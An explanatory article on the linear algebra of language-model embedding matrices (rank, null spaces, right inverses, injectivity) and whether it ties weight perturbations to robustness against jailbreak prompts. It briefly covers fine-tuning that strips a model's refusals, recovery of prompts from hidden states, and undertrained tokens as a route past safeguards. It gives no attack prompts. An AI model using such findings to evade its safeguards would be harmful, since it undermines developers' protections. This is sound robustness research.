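# Whether token embedding matrices are invertible, and what their rank implies for the robustness of language models to adversarial input

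## The embedding matrix and the claim made about it

A language model's tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, and the token embedding matrix holds one vector for each token in that vocabulary. All later computation in the model starts from those vectors. The matrix matters to AI safety because some researchers argue that its rank lets a change to the model's weights have the same effect as a change to its input, so a model that tolerates one should also tolerate the other. If they are right, engineers could learn something about a model's resistance to malicious prompts by adding noise to its weights, which is much easier than trying every prompt.

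### From a prompt to vectors

Qwen2.5-7B is a language model from Alibaba's Qwen team whose weights anyone can download. Its model page has a sample request with the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A typical tokenizer splits this into seven tokens: "What", " is", " the", " capital", " of", " France" and "?". The spaces are part of the tokens, so "France" and " France" are separate entries in the vocabulary. Qwen2.5's vocabulary has 151,643 regular tokens and 22 control tokens, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). Other open models have vocabularies in the same range. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) lists 100,278 tokens for OLMo 2 and 128,256 for Llama 3.1.

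Every token has a number, its place in the vocabulary. The one-hot vector for token number $i$, written $e_i$, has a 1 at place $i$ and a 0 at every other place. Any piece of text therefore becomes a finite sequence of one-hot vectors, which is how *Mathematics of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) sets up the input to a model. The embedding matrix $W$ has $d$ rows and $V$ columns, where $V$ is the number of vocabulary entries and $d$ is the length of each token's vector. Multiplying $W$ by $e_i$ picks out column $i$, and that column is the token's vector. (Real code skips the multiplication and reads the vector from memory, and it usually stores the table the other way round, with one row per token. The result is the same.)

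Qwen2.5-7B has $d$ = 3,584 and $V$ = 152,064, according to its configuration file on Hugging Face. So $W$ holds about 545 million numbers, some 7 percent of the model's 7.6 billion parameters. The seven tokens of the prompt become seven vectors of 3,584 numbers. Qwen2.5 handles position inside its attention layers, so the first layer receives the columns of $W$ unchanged. Some older designs first add a second vector to mark each token's position.

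The matrix has 152,064 columns, 399 more than the number of tokens. The extra columns are padding and are never used to embed text. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2 Technical Report*, attribute the surplus in the previous generation of the model to the needs of distributed training. The newer Qwen3.8 also has padding, since *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) counts 248,320 entries in the model's table, of which the tokenizer uses 248,077. Padding is harmless in use, but anyone who computes properties of "the embedding matrix" has to decide whether to include it.

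The embedding matrix is easy to confuse with the unembedding matrix at the other end of the model. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, "starts with a token embedding", runs through a series of processing blocks and ends with a token unembedding, according to Transformer Circuits Thread. The unembedding matrix turns the last hidden vector into one score per token, called a logit, and the model derives its next-token probabilities from these logits. Like the embedding matrix, the unembedding matrix has one vector of length $d$ for every vocabulary entry.

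Some models use a single matrix for both jobs, a design called tied embeddings. The Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters do this, while those with 7 billion or more have two separate matrices. The smaller models probably share the matrix to save parameters. In the smallest Qwen2 model, the matrix is 896 by about 151,600, or 136 million numbers, which is over a quarter of the whole model, and a second matrix would add as many again. If somebody measures the rank of an unembedding matrix, the result applies to the embedding matrix only if the model ties the two.

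### Rank, onto, injective, invertible

A toy example is enough to fix the vocabulary of linear algebra. Suppose a model has three tokens and vectors of length two:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The token vectors are the columns: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its outputs. The rank of $W$ is 2, the largest possible with two rows, so $W$ has full row rank. It is therefore onto, meaning that $W$ sends some input to every vector in the two-dimensional output space. A matrix with more columns than rows may or may not be onto, according to Georgia Tech's linear algebra textbook. If the second row of $W$ were a multiple of the first, all three token vectors would lie on one line, and $W$ could produce only vectors on that line.

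The null space is the set of inputs that $W$ sends to zero. In the example, it contains (1, 1, −1) and all its multiples, because the first two columns add up to the third. Adding any vector from the null space to an input does not change the output.

A map is injective if different inputs always give different outputs, so whether the toy matrix is injective depends on which inputs are allowed. It is injective on tokens, because the three one-hot vectors give three different columns, but not on arbitrary lists of three numbers, because it maps both (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) to (1, 1). An invertible map is one that another map can undo completely, which requires it to be both injective and onto; the American Institute of Mathematics' *Section IVLT Invertible Linear Transformations* develops the notion this way. People sometimes call an embedding "invertible" in a looser sense, meaning only that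 one can tell from a vector which token it belongs to. This requires only injectivity on the one-hot vectors, so it can hold even when the matrix is not invertible in the strict sense.

### Three places where an input can change

With the model's weights fixed, someone can change its input at three points. The argument about rank moves quickly between these points, so it helps to distinguish them.

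The first point is the text, where an attacker can reword the prompt, add sentences, insert odd characters or switch language. Each change produces a different sequence of tokens, possibly of a different length. The number of possible sequences is enormous but finite. For example, seven tokens from Qwen2.5's vocabulary allow at most about 2 × 10³⁶ sequences. The options are also discrete, so no prompt can contain a token that is nine tenths " France" and one tenth " Spain".

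Such a mixture does exist at the second point, the one-hot vector. Replacing $e_i$ with an arbitrary list of $V$ real numbers gives a relaxed one-hot input, and multiplying it by $W$ yields a weighted sum of token vectors. The weights may be fractional or negative, and all 152,064 of them may be nonzero. Researchers use this relaxation because it lets them compute, with calculus, the direction in which a small change to the input would most affect the model's output, which they cannot do directly on a list of words.

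Finally, an embedding-space perturbation bypasses $W$ and changes the token vectors directly, for example by adding a small vector to the 3,584 numbers that represent " France". For the seven-token prompt, there are 25,088 numbers to adjust, compared with a little over a million for the relaxed input.

A user of an ordinary API, the interface through which companies sell access to a model, controls only the text. In Qwen's sample request, the prompt is sent as a string of characters, and the tokenizer and the lookup in $W$ run on the server. The other two kinds of change require a copy of the weights, or at least control over the software that runs them. Anyone can get the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, but outsiders generally have neither the weights nor that control for a closed commercial model. They must therefore enter any attack they develop on another model as text.

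Every text gives a sequence of one-hot vectors, which are special cases of relaxed inputs, and $W$ maps each relaxed input to a point in embedding space. The relaxed inputs reach all of embedding space exactly when $W$ is onto. But text can produce at most 151,665 points in this 3,584-dimensional space at each position in the prompt, one for each token, whatever the rank of $W$.

### The claim

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse, such as a request for help with a crime. A weight perturbation is a change to the model's parameters while the input stays the same. It may be random noise or the result of fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. Fine-tuning can easily undo a model's refusals. Chen, Dong and their co-authors quote earlier work in which training GPT-3.5-turbo on ten harmful examples for five epochs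 (passes through the data) raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8 to 88.8 percent. In the same work, training a chat model for one epoch on a harmless, general instruction-following dataset raised its rate from 5.5 to 31.8 percent.

These two weaknesses look alike, and Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) propose a common explanation in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (also circulated as *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*). When they add random noise to all of a model's parameters, its benchmark scores stay almost level until the noise reaches a certain size, then collapse. They call the level region a basin. When they instead search for the most damaging direction, a very small step ruins the model. They use the embedding matrix to extend their argument from this worst-direction fragility in the weights to prompts.

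Let $x$ be the input to the embedding matrix, $\delta_W$ a change to the matrix and $\delta_x$ a change to the input. The first layer of the model then receives one of two things:

$$(W+\delta_W)x = Wx+\delta_W x \qquad\text{or}\qquad W(x+\delta_x)=Wx+W\delta_x$$

If $\delta_W x = W\delta_x$, then $(W + \delta_W)x$ and $W(x + \delta_x)$ are the same vector. The rest of the model depends only on this vector, so its output is the same as well. If $W$ is onto, such a $\delta_x$ exists for every $\delta_W x$. In the toy example, suppose that a weight change moves the vector of the first token from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0.2). Keeping the original weights and feeding in (1.1, 0.2, 0) instead of (1, 0, 0) has the same effect. The new input is a relaxed one and corresponds to no token.

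Chen and colleagues state the consequence in two forms. In their introduction, they write that if some $\delta_W$ makes the model fail, there "always exists" an input change that also makes it fail, and that this "explains the vulnerability" of language models to jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. Later, under the label "Intuition", they write that a model that withstands every weight change up to a certain size also withstands every input change that has the same effect on the first activation as one of those weight changes. This second form leads into a theorem that limits how much swapping tokens in a prompt can harm the model's average behaviour under random noise in its weights.

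The two forms are converses. The first is that a harmful weight change implies a harmful input change, and the second amounts to the claim that a harmful input change, if small enough in the relevant sense, implies a harmful weight change. Neither follows from the other, so each needs its own argument, and the rank of $W$ may play a different role in each.

Chen and colleagues describe the embedding layers as onto and explain this as "column full-rank". Their formulas use $W$ as the $d$ by $V$ matrix that multiplies a one-hot vector, and such a matrix is onto when it has full *row* rank. It cannot have full column rank, because that would require 152,064 independent vectors in a space of 3,584 dimensions. The phrase does fit the transposed table that code stores, with one row per token, and this is probably where it comes from. The slip doesn't affect their argument, but a reader who takes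 "column full-rank" literally could conclude that $W$ is injective on all inputs, which is a different and much stronger property.

The claim combines three questions that call for different kinds of evidence. The first is whether $W$ is invertible or, if not, which one-sided inverse it has. The shape of the matrix settles part of this, and the rest requires inspecting actual weights. The second is whether a weight change can reproduce the effect of an input change and vice versa, for which inputs, and how large the change must be. If the required $\delta_x$ is very large, its existence would be weak evidence about robustness to small changes. The third is whether a result about the embedding matrix extends to the whole model, since $\delta_W$ changes only that matrix, whereas the noise and fine-tuning that Chen and colleagues study change all of the parameters.

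This argument may not bound jailbreaks. Its $\delta_x$ can be any vector of real numbers, but someone using an API can only submit text. They can also replace the original prompt entirely, for example with three new paragraphs.

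## What algebra settles about invertibility

A matrix with more columns than rows is never invertible, whatever its entries are. The embedding matrices of all the models named so far have far more columns than rows, so training cannot make any of them invertible. At best, it can make them onto.

### Counting dimensions

The null space of $W$ is the set of solutions to $Wx = 0$, a system of $d$ linear equations in $V$ unknowns. Gaussian elimination expresses at most $d$ of the unknowns in terms of the rest, so at least $V - d$ unknowns remain free. Since $V$ is larger than $d$, some nonzero vector $n$ solves the system. Then $W(x+n) = Wx$ for every $x$, so two different inputs have the same output and no map can undo $W$.

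The null space of $W$ has dimension $V$ minus the rank of $W$, by the rank–nullity theorem. The rank cannot exceed $d$, so the null space has at least $V - d$ dimensions, and it has exactly that many when $W$ is onto.

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists the published configurations of various open models. *Reviser* (2026) gives the same figures for Qwen2.5-7B and also includes figures for the 32-billion-parameter version.

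| Model | $d$ | $V$ | Null space if $W$ is onto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 152,064 | 148,480 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,120 | 152,064 | 146,944 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 151,936 | 147,840 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 100,352 | 96,256 |

Dropping the 399 padding columns of Qwen2.5-7B lowers the minimum dimension of its null space to 148,081. With or without them, nearly 98 percent of the dimensions of a relaxed one-hot input have no effect on the model. If someone adds Gaussian noise of equal variance to all 152,064 entries of a one-hot vector, on average at least 97.6 percent of the noise's squared length lies in the null space and never reaches the first layer.

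The phrase "column full-rank" in Chen and colleagues fits the stored table with one row per token, whose 3,584 columns can all be independent. If they are, the table is injective as a map from vectors of length $d$ to lists of $V$ scores, meaning that different vectors always give different scores. An unembedding matrix computes this map at the model's output. Input embedding goes in the other direction, so the columns' independence doesn't establish that different relaxed inputs get different embeddings.

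By contrast, in a model that reads raw bytes, with 256 vocabulary entries and vectors of length 4,096, $W$ could be injective on every relaxed input but could never be onto. The argument that input changes can copy weight changes would then lose its main premise, that $W$ is onto.

### Tokens and mixtures of tokens

The toy matrix, with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), is injective on its three tokens but not on relaxed inputs, because the relaxed input (1, 1, 0) gives the same vector as token 3. (That input is not the two-token prompt "token 1, token 2", which reaches the first layer as two separate vectors.)

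Rank does not determine whether all tokens have different vectors. If the third column becomes (1, 0), the matrix still has rank 2 and is still onto, but tokens 1 and 3 have the same vector. With the columns (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the rank falls to 1 and the matrix is no longer onto, yet all three vectors are different. Finding duplicate token vectors in a real model requires comparing its columns. Qwen2.5-7B has about 11.6 billion pairs of columns, which a computer can easily compare.

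Allowing only proper mixtures of tokens, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, ensures injectivity in the toy example but not in Qwen2.5-7B. In the toy example, the three token vectors are the corners of a triangle, and every point in the triangle corresponds to exactly one mixture. In Qwen2.5-7B, the condition on the sum removes at most one dimension from the null space and leaves at least 148,479, so many different mixtures of tokens have the same embedding.

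### Going back from a vector

If $W$ is onto, it has a right inverse, a $V$ by $d$ matrix $R$ with $WR = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. For any target vector $v$ in embedding space, $Rv$ is a relaxed input that $W$ maps to $v$. Chen and colleagues need only this right inverse to find an input change that matches a given weight change.

There are infinitely many right inverses. One for the toy matrix sends $(a, b)$ to $(a, b, 0)$ and never uses token 3. Adding null-space vectors to the columns of $R$ gives others. The Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, written $W^+$, is the right inverse that always returns the shortest possible relaxed input. When $W$ has full row rank, the formula is

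$$W^+ = W^\top (WW^\top)^{-1}, \qquad\text{and for the toy matrix}\qquad W^+=\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

$WW^+$ is the identity, but $W^+W$ is not. For example, $W$ maps token 3's one-hot vector (0, 0, 1) to (1, 1), but $W^+$ maps (1, 1) to (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) instead of back to (0, 0, 1). Applying $W$ to (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) gives (1, 1) again.

The round trip recovers the input much less accurately for a real model than for the toy matrix. Each diagonal entry of $W^+W$ is the weight on the correct token in the returned input, and these entries sum to the rank of $W$. Their average is therefore at most $d/V$, which is 2/3 for the toy matrix and about 0.024 for Qwen2.5-7B. Comparing a vector with the columns of $W$ is a better way to identify its token than applying the pseudoinverse.

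The existence of a right inverse also doesn't determine how large its outputs are. If we multiply the second row of the toy matrix by 0.001, the columns become (1, 0), (0, 0.001) and (1, 0.001), and the rank is still 2. But the length of the shortest relaxed input that produces the vector (0, 1) grows from 0.82 to 816. The smallest singular value $\sigma_{\min}$, which is the least factor by which $W$ stretches a vector orthogonal to its null space, drops from 1 to about 0.0012. In general, some input change of length at most $\|v\|/\sigma_{\min}$ produces the output change $v$, and when $v$ lies in the worst direction, the input change must be at least that long.

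Full rank is a very weak property. The matrices that lack it have zero volume in the space of all $d$ by $V$ matrices, so adding a little random noise to any matrix almost surely gives it full rank. The smallest singular value is more informative because it equals the size of the smallest change to $W$ that would lower its rank. For a trained model, this value has to be measured.

### Injectivity of whole models

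*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer almost surely gives different prompts different hidden states. This is consistent with the results above because the inputs are sequences of tokens. A finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many prompts, which can all have different outputs in a space of any dimension, even on a line. "Invertible" in the title has the looser sense that the hidden state determines the prompt.

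Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last layer's hidden vector at the final position of prompt $s$, from which a model with parameters $\theta$ computes its next-token probabilities. Their theorem is that, with probability one, $r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$ for all pairs of different prompts, under the following assumptions. The model is a decoder-only transformer, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, with $d$ at least 4 and at least one attention head per block. Every component is real-analytic, meaning that near each point it equals a convergent power series; common activation functions such as GELU qualify. The initial parameters come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. Training consists of finitely many gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

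The proof begins with a single pair of prompts and the squared distance between their hidden vectors:

$$h(\theta)=\|r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\|^2$$

Since $h$ is real-analytic, either it is zero for every $\theta$ or its zeros form a set of measure zero, which takes up no volume in parameter space. A single parameter setting with $h(\theta) \neq 0$ rules out the first case. Nikolaou and colleagues find one by switching off everything except the token and position vectors and choosing these to be different if the prompts differ in their last token or their length, or by setting one attention head to carry the first mismatched token to the last position if the prompts differ only earlier on. A random initialization therefore has probability zero of making this pair collide. There are finitely many pairs, so the probability that any of them collides is also zero.

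Training might still move the parameters onto the collision set. Nikolaou and colleagues rule this out by showing that a gradient step is a real-analytic map whose Jacobian determinant vanishes only on a set of measure zero. Such a step can stretch or fold parameter space, but it cannot flatten a region with positive volume onto a set with zero volume, so the parameters still have a density after every step.

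This proof does not use the rank of the embedding matrix. However, if two tokens have exactly the same vector, prompts that differ only in which of the two they use have identical hidden states in every layer. Nikolaou and colleagues list this as a way to construct a collision by hand.

The theorem applies to real numbers, but a computer stores parameters on a finite grid, which has measure zero, just like the set of exceptions the theorem allows. "With probability one" is therefore not a strict guarantee for stored weights. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) raises this caveat and extends the theorem to smooth optimizers such as Adam, but it doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates, both of which are common in practice. For deployed models, the evidence for injectivity therefore comes from tests.

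Nikolaou and colleagues searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts drawn from Wikipedia, web text and code, which took about 5 billion comparisons. They counted two prompts as colliding if their hidden states were within 10⁻⁶ of each other, and no pair came that close in any layer of any model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 after the last. In a harder test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, appended every vocabulary token to each, compared the results and again found no collisions. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model, which fits Gemma's vocabulary, but GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give about 13 billion. Both tests cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts, since Qwen2.5's vocabulary allows some 10³⁶ prompts of just seven tokens.

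For a finite set of prompts, von Strauss defines the margin $m$ as the smallest distance between any two of their states. If every state moves by less than $m/2$, no two can coincide. Moving the two closest states by $m/2$ each, to their midpoint, makes them coincide. Rounding is one way of moving the states. In tests on a corpus of 100,000 texts, Llama-3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters had no exact collisions at full precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, concentrated in the deeper layers.

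Nikolaou and colleagues, by contrast, rounded the *weights* of several models to 4 bits and found no collisions. The two results are compatible because rounding the weights produces a model with different parameters, and that model may well be injective, whereas rounding the hidden states applies a many-to-one map after the model has computed them.

### Recovering a prompt and predicting behaviour

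Nikolaou and colleagues also present an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its hidden states. It requires the model's weights and the states at every position in one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It repeats this at each later position, keeping the tokens it has already recovered. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, a prompt of $T$ tokens takes at most $T \times V$ trials. In a test on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token and took 28 seconds per prompt on average, while trying tokens in random order took over an hour. The method tolerates noise in a state if the noise is smaller than half the smallest distance between the states of any two candidate tokens.

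For privacy purposes, stored or transmitted hidden states are therefore as sensitive as the text itself. An independent test broadly supports this. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) adjust a free vector in embedding space until GPT-2 reproduces the target state, and only then look for a nearby token. Their baseline recovered 66.9 percent of ten-token prompts exactly, rising to 97.5 percent with twice as many steps and five times as many candidate tokens. SIPIT's released code recovered every prompt in their comparison and was much faster.

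Słowikowski and Majewski's failed searches are more relevant to robustness than their successful ones. Sometimes the free vector reproduced the target state but settled near the wrong token, most often when the correct token was a common function word in a crowded part of the embedding matrix. They infer that the search space contains flat or nearly degenerate regions. Some of these failures may instead reflect the tolerance, since the search stops once the mean squared error falls below 10⁻⁴. If they are right, though, distinct points in embedding space can lead to nearly the same hidden state even when every actual token leads to a different one.

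Neither the theorem nor successful recovery shows whether a small change to a prompt will alter the model's behaviour. Injectivity means that different prompts produce different hidden states, but robustness requires the difference in output to stay small. For example, the functions $x/1000$ and $1000x$ are both injective, and one can recover $x$ exactly from either. But a change of 0.01 in $x$ changes the first by 0.00001 and the second by 10.

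The same problem affects a second measure that von Strauss uses, the co-Lipschitz constant. This is the smallest value, over all pairs of prompts, of the distance between their hidden states divided by the number of tokens in which the prompts differ. In practice, von Strauss estimates it from the lowest 1 percent of sampled pairs. After correction for the overall size of the states, Llama models tend to have higher values than Qwen models, which von Strauss interprets as greater worst-case sensitivity to token edits. It is hard to see how that follows, because the constant describes the edits that move the hidden state least, while an attacker looks for edits that change the output most.

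Different hidden states can give the same next-token probabilities. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) shows that the vector multiplied by the unembedding matrix affects these probabilities only through its dot products with differences between unembedding vectors. Any part of the vector orthogonal to all those differences has no effect. Even if the differences span the whole space, different hidden states can still give the same probabilities in the model defined by Nikolaou and colleagues, because it applies layer normalization to $r$ before the unembedding matrix. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the entries, so adding 1 to every entry of $r$ changes the hidden state but not the probabilities. When the probabilities do differ, a model that always picks the most likely token will still produce the same text unless the difference changes which token is most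 likely.

Suppose one model refuses a harmful request but complies when an attacker adds a paragraph to it, while another model refuses both versions. Both models can be injective. The first must have different hidden states for the two prompts, because it answers them differently. SIPIT would recover the same two prompts from either model's hidden states and weights.

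## What inspection of open weights shows

Almost every matrix has full rank, but trained matrices aren't random, so determining whether $W$ is onto requires inspecting the actual weights. The clearest published measurements are of the unembedding matrix, at the model's output.

### Full rank at the output

*AdaDecode* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) speeds up text generation by predicting easy tokens from a model's middle layers. Each middle layer's unembedding matrix is the model's original one multiplied by a $d$ by $d$ matrix. To justify this, the paper computes the singular values of the original matrix in three models.

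| Model | Unembedding matrix (as stored) | Nonzero singular values | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 × 4,096 | 4,096 | 1.453 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 32,016 × 5,120 | 5,120 | 1.104 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 32,000 × 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.836 |

The rank equals the hidden size $d$ in all three. Wei and colleagues count any non-zero singular value toward the rank. They don't report the largest singular value, so the condition number (the largest singular value divided by the smallest) can't be calculated from the table.

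They also argue that the smallest singular values are too large for the full rank to come from randomness or noise, but a random matrix can have a larger one. A $V$ by $d$ matrix of independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation $s$ has a smallest singular value of about $s(\sqrt V-\sqrt d)$. With $s$ = 0.02, a common choice at the start of training, this is about 5.9 for a matrix of the Llama shape, four times the measured value. The table shows that the matrices have full rank, but not that training is the reason.

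Their proof has a separate problem. They claim that multiplying the original matrix by a suitable $d$ by $d$ matrix can produce any $V$ by $d$ matrix. It can only produce matrices whose columns lie in the $d$-dimensional space spanned by the original's columns, which is a small part of a $V$-dimensional space. The term "column full-rank" is easily misread this way, but the measurements don't depend on this claim.

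None of this measures the input matrix $W$. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) lists the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models tested there as having separate input and output matrices, and the models in the table descend from those. Every training step adjusts all the output vectors, but it adjusts an input vector only if that token occurs in the batch, apart from any weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero). The input matrix very likely has full rank too, because full rank is such a weak property, but its smallest singular value could be quite different.

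### Spectra of input matrices

Nobody seems to have published a systematic survey of the rank or smallest singular values of open models' input embedding matrices. Scattered studies of their spectra use several notions of dimension that are easy to mistake for rank.

GPT-2 uses the same embedding matrix for input and output, so a measurement of that matrix applies to both. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) subtracts the average token vector from GPT-2's 50,257 vectors of length 768 and computes the singular values of the result. About 10 to 30 of them stand out, and the rest form a flat bulk that resembles noise. The study sets no threshold for rank, and counts a direction as signal if it separates from the noise curve. The flat bulk suggests that the remaining 740 or so directions all carry some variation, as expected of a matrix with full rank.

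Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, plot the singular values of token embedding matrices from several models and find a steep drop. They conclude that the matrices have a "non-full effective rank", well below the maximum. Effective rank is not rank. A standard definition comes from Roy and Vetterli, and *The Secret is in the Spectra* (2020) uses it to compare word embeddings across languages. It turns the singular values into proportions and takes the exponential of their entropy:

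$$\mathrm{erank}(W)=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

The effective rank is $d$ if all $d$ singular values are equal, and close to 1 if one of them dominates. The toy matrix has an effective rank of 1.93. Multiplying its second row by 0.001 lowers the effective rank to 1.01, although the matrix is still onto.

The difference matters for Deng and colleagues' own definition of a "latent token", an artificial input vector that they feed to the model in place of a word. They allow any linear combination of token vectors and describe this as keeping to the embedding subspace. If $W$ is onto, that subspace is the whole space and the definition excludes nothing. (Their method then uses only nonnegative weights that add up to 1, which does exclude most vectors.)

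*The Secret is in the Spectra* also defines an effective condition number, which replaces the smallest singular value with the one at the position of the effective rank, on the grounds that the smallest may only capture noise. This may be sensible for comparing languages, but it can't bound how long an input change must be, because the worst case depends on $\sigma_{\min}$.

Evidence also suggests that directions with small singular values can matter a lot to a model. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested ten open models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Xu sorted the directions of the last hidden vector by how strongly the unembedding matrix stretches them, after adjusting the matrix for normalization and for shifts common to all logits. Xu then replaced the part of the vector in the bottom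 5 percent of directions with its average over other texts, and compared the effect with random changes of the same length. The replacements moved the logits less than the random changes did, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. This is probably because a model's leading candidates for the next token, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the", differ along directions in which the vocabulary as a whole hardly varies.

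Individual documents varied a lot around the average, and the bottom band had the larger effect in only 47 to 68 percent of them, depending on the model. Later layers can also damp or amplify a change made at the input, but not one made at the output. Still, a direction in embedding space isn't necessarily harmless just because token vectors vary little along it.

Other researchers estimate the intrinsic dimension of the token vectors, which is roughly the number of coordinates needed to specify a position among them. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) finds a value far below the nominal dimension in Pythia models, and *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with about 150,000 vocabulary entries. A low intrinsic dimension is also compatible with full rank. A helix, for example, is a one-dimensional curve whose points span all three dimensions.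 Strictly speaking, any finite set of points has dimension zero, as *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) points out, so these estimates describe how the points are spaced at a chosen scale.

### Running the check

Anyone with a public checkpoint can measure the rank directly. For Qwen2.5-7B, this means loading the input table $W$, converting it to double precision (about 4.4 gigabytes) and computing $WW^\top$, which is only 3,584 by 3,584. The square roots of its eigenvalues are the singular values of $W$. This should take minutes on an ordinary computer. Forming $WW^\top$ loses some accuracy, so a singular value decomposition of $W$ itself is better if the smallest singular value is below about 10⁻⁸ of the largest.

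The computed rank depends on the tolerance used. Rounding usually turns a singular value that should be zero into a tiny positive number, so software counts only values above some tolerance. The default in NumPy, a common numerical library, is the largest singular value times the longer side of the matrix times the machine precision. For this matrix in double precision, the tolerance is a harmless 3 × 10⁻¹¹ or so of the largest value. In single precision it is 1.8 percent, and NumPy would report a loss of rank for any matrix of this size with a condition number above 55. A useful report would give the largest and smallest singular values and the tolerance along with the rank.

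A rank test should also leave out the padding columns of $W$. Extra columns can raise the singular values but never lower them, so the matrix without padding gives the stricter test.

### What can lower the rank or blur it

Land and Bartolo looked for tokens that rarely or never appear in a model's training data. Such tokens exist because developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from different data. In models with untied embeddings, the input vectors of these tokens either shrink towards zero through weight decay or stay near their small initial values. They took the 2 percent of each vocabulary that seemed most likely to be undertrained and prompted the model to repeat each token, counting a token as undertrained if its probability stayed below 1 percent. They confirmed 14 undertrained tokens in Pythia 6.7B, 556 in Llama 3 8B, 2,450 in Qwen1.5 32B and 3,161 in Gemma 2B. Undertrained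 tokens typically make up 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary.

Undertrained tokens are unlikely to lower the rank, since even without its 556 undertrained tokens, Llama 3 8B has 127,700 columns to span 4,096 dimensions. Duplicate vectors are just as unlikely to lower it. Both make tokens harder to tell apart, however, because duplicates are identical and vectors that have all shrunk towards zero lie close together. Users can type many undertrained tokens, and Land and Bartolo warn that attackers could use them to push a model outside the range of its training and past its safeguards. Some other vocabulary entries are unreachable, meaning that no text produces them, so text can reach slightly fewer points than there are entries in the vocabulary.

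Rounding the entries of $W$ to low precision adds an error matrix $\Delta$, and no singular value can move by more than $\|\Delta\|$, the largest singular value of $\Delta$. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026) use this inequality in *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* to argue that rounding distorts the smallest singular values most in relative terms. Their experiments cover matrices in the inner layers of a small GPT-2-style model rather than the token table, but the inequality holds for any matrix. It implies that rounding can lower the rank only if $\|\Delta\|$ is at least $\sigma_{\min}$.

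For Llama-3.1-8B's unembedding matrix, if the rounding errors are independent with standard deviation $s$, then $\|\Delta\|$ is about $s(\sqrt V+\sqrt d)$, or $422s$. It would reach 1.453 only if $s$ were about 0.0034. The 16-bit format in which developers usually publish weights changes an entry of 0.01 by at most 0.00003, which is far below that. A simple 4-bit scheme, applied to a block of weights whose largest entry is 0.05, makes errors of around 0.002, which is close enough to 0.0034 to be a concern.

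Rounding is more likely to hide a loss of rank than to cause one, because rounding errors behave much like random noise. Suppose training had produced a matrix with 3,584 rows but rank 3,000. After rounding, it would almost certainly have 3,584 nonzero singular values, but the smallest 584 would be no larger than the rounding error. So it makes more sense to compare $\sigma_{\min}$ with the expected rounding error than with zero.

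A model's design can guarantee that its embedding matrix lacks full row rank. ALBERT, a text-encoding model that Google researchers released in 2019, saves parameters by giving each token a vector of length 128 and multiplying it by a second matrix to reach the hidden size, which is 4,096 in the largest version. The product of the two matrices has rank at most 128, so it cannot be onto. If a weight change moved a token's vector out of that 128-dimensional subspace, no relaxed input could reproduce the new vector. Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 don't factorize their embeddings this way.

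### Models with more than one input table

Some recent designs no longer have a single matrix $W$ through which all the input passes. They add tables for n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) computes the vector for the token $t_i$ at position $i$ as

$$e_i=\frac{1}{N}\Big(E_0(t_i)+\sum_{n=2}^{N}E_n\big(\mathcal H_n(t_{i-n+1},\dots,t_i)\big)\Big)$$

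Here $E_0$ is the ordinary token table, $E_n$ is a table for runs of length $n$, and the hash function $\mathcal H_n$ converts a run of token numbers into a row number. One can still line up all the tables as one wide matrix, which is onto whenever $E_0$ is, because extra columns never lower the rank.

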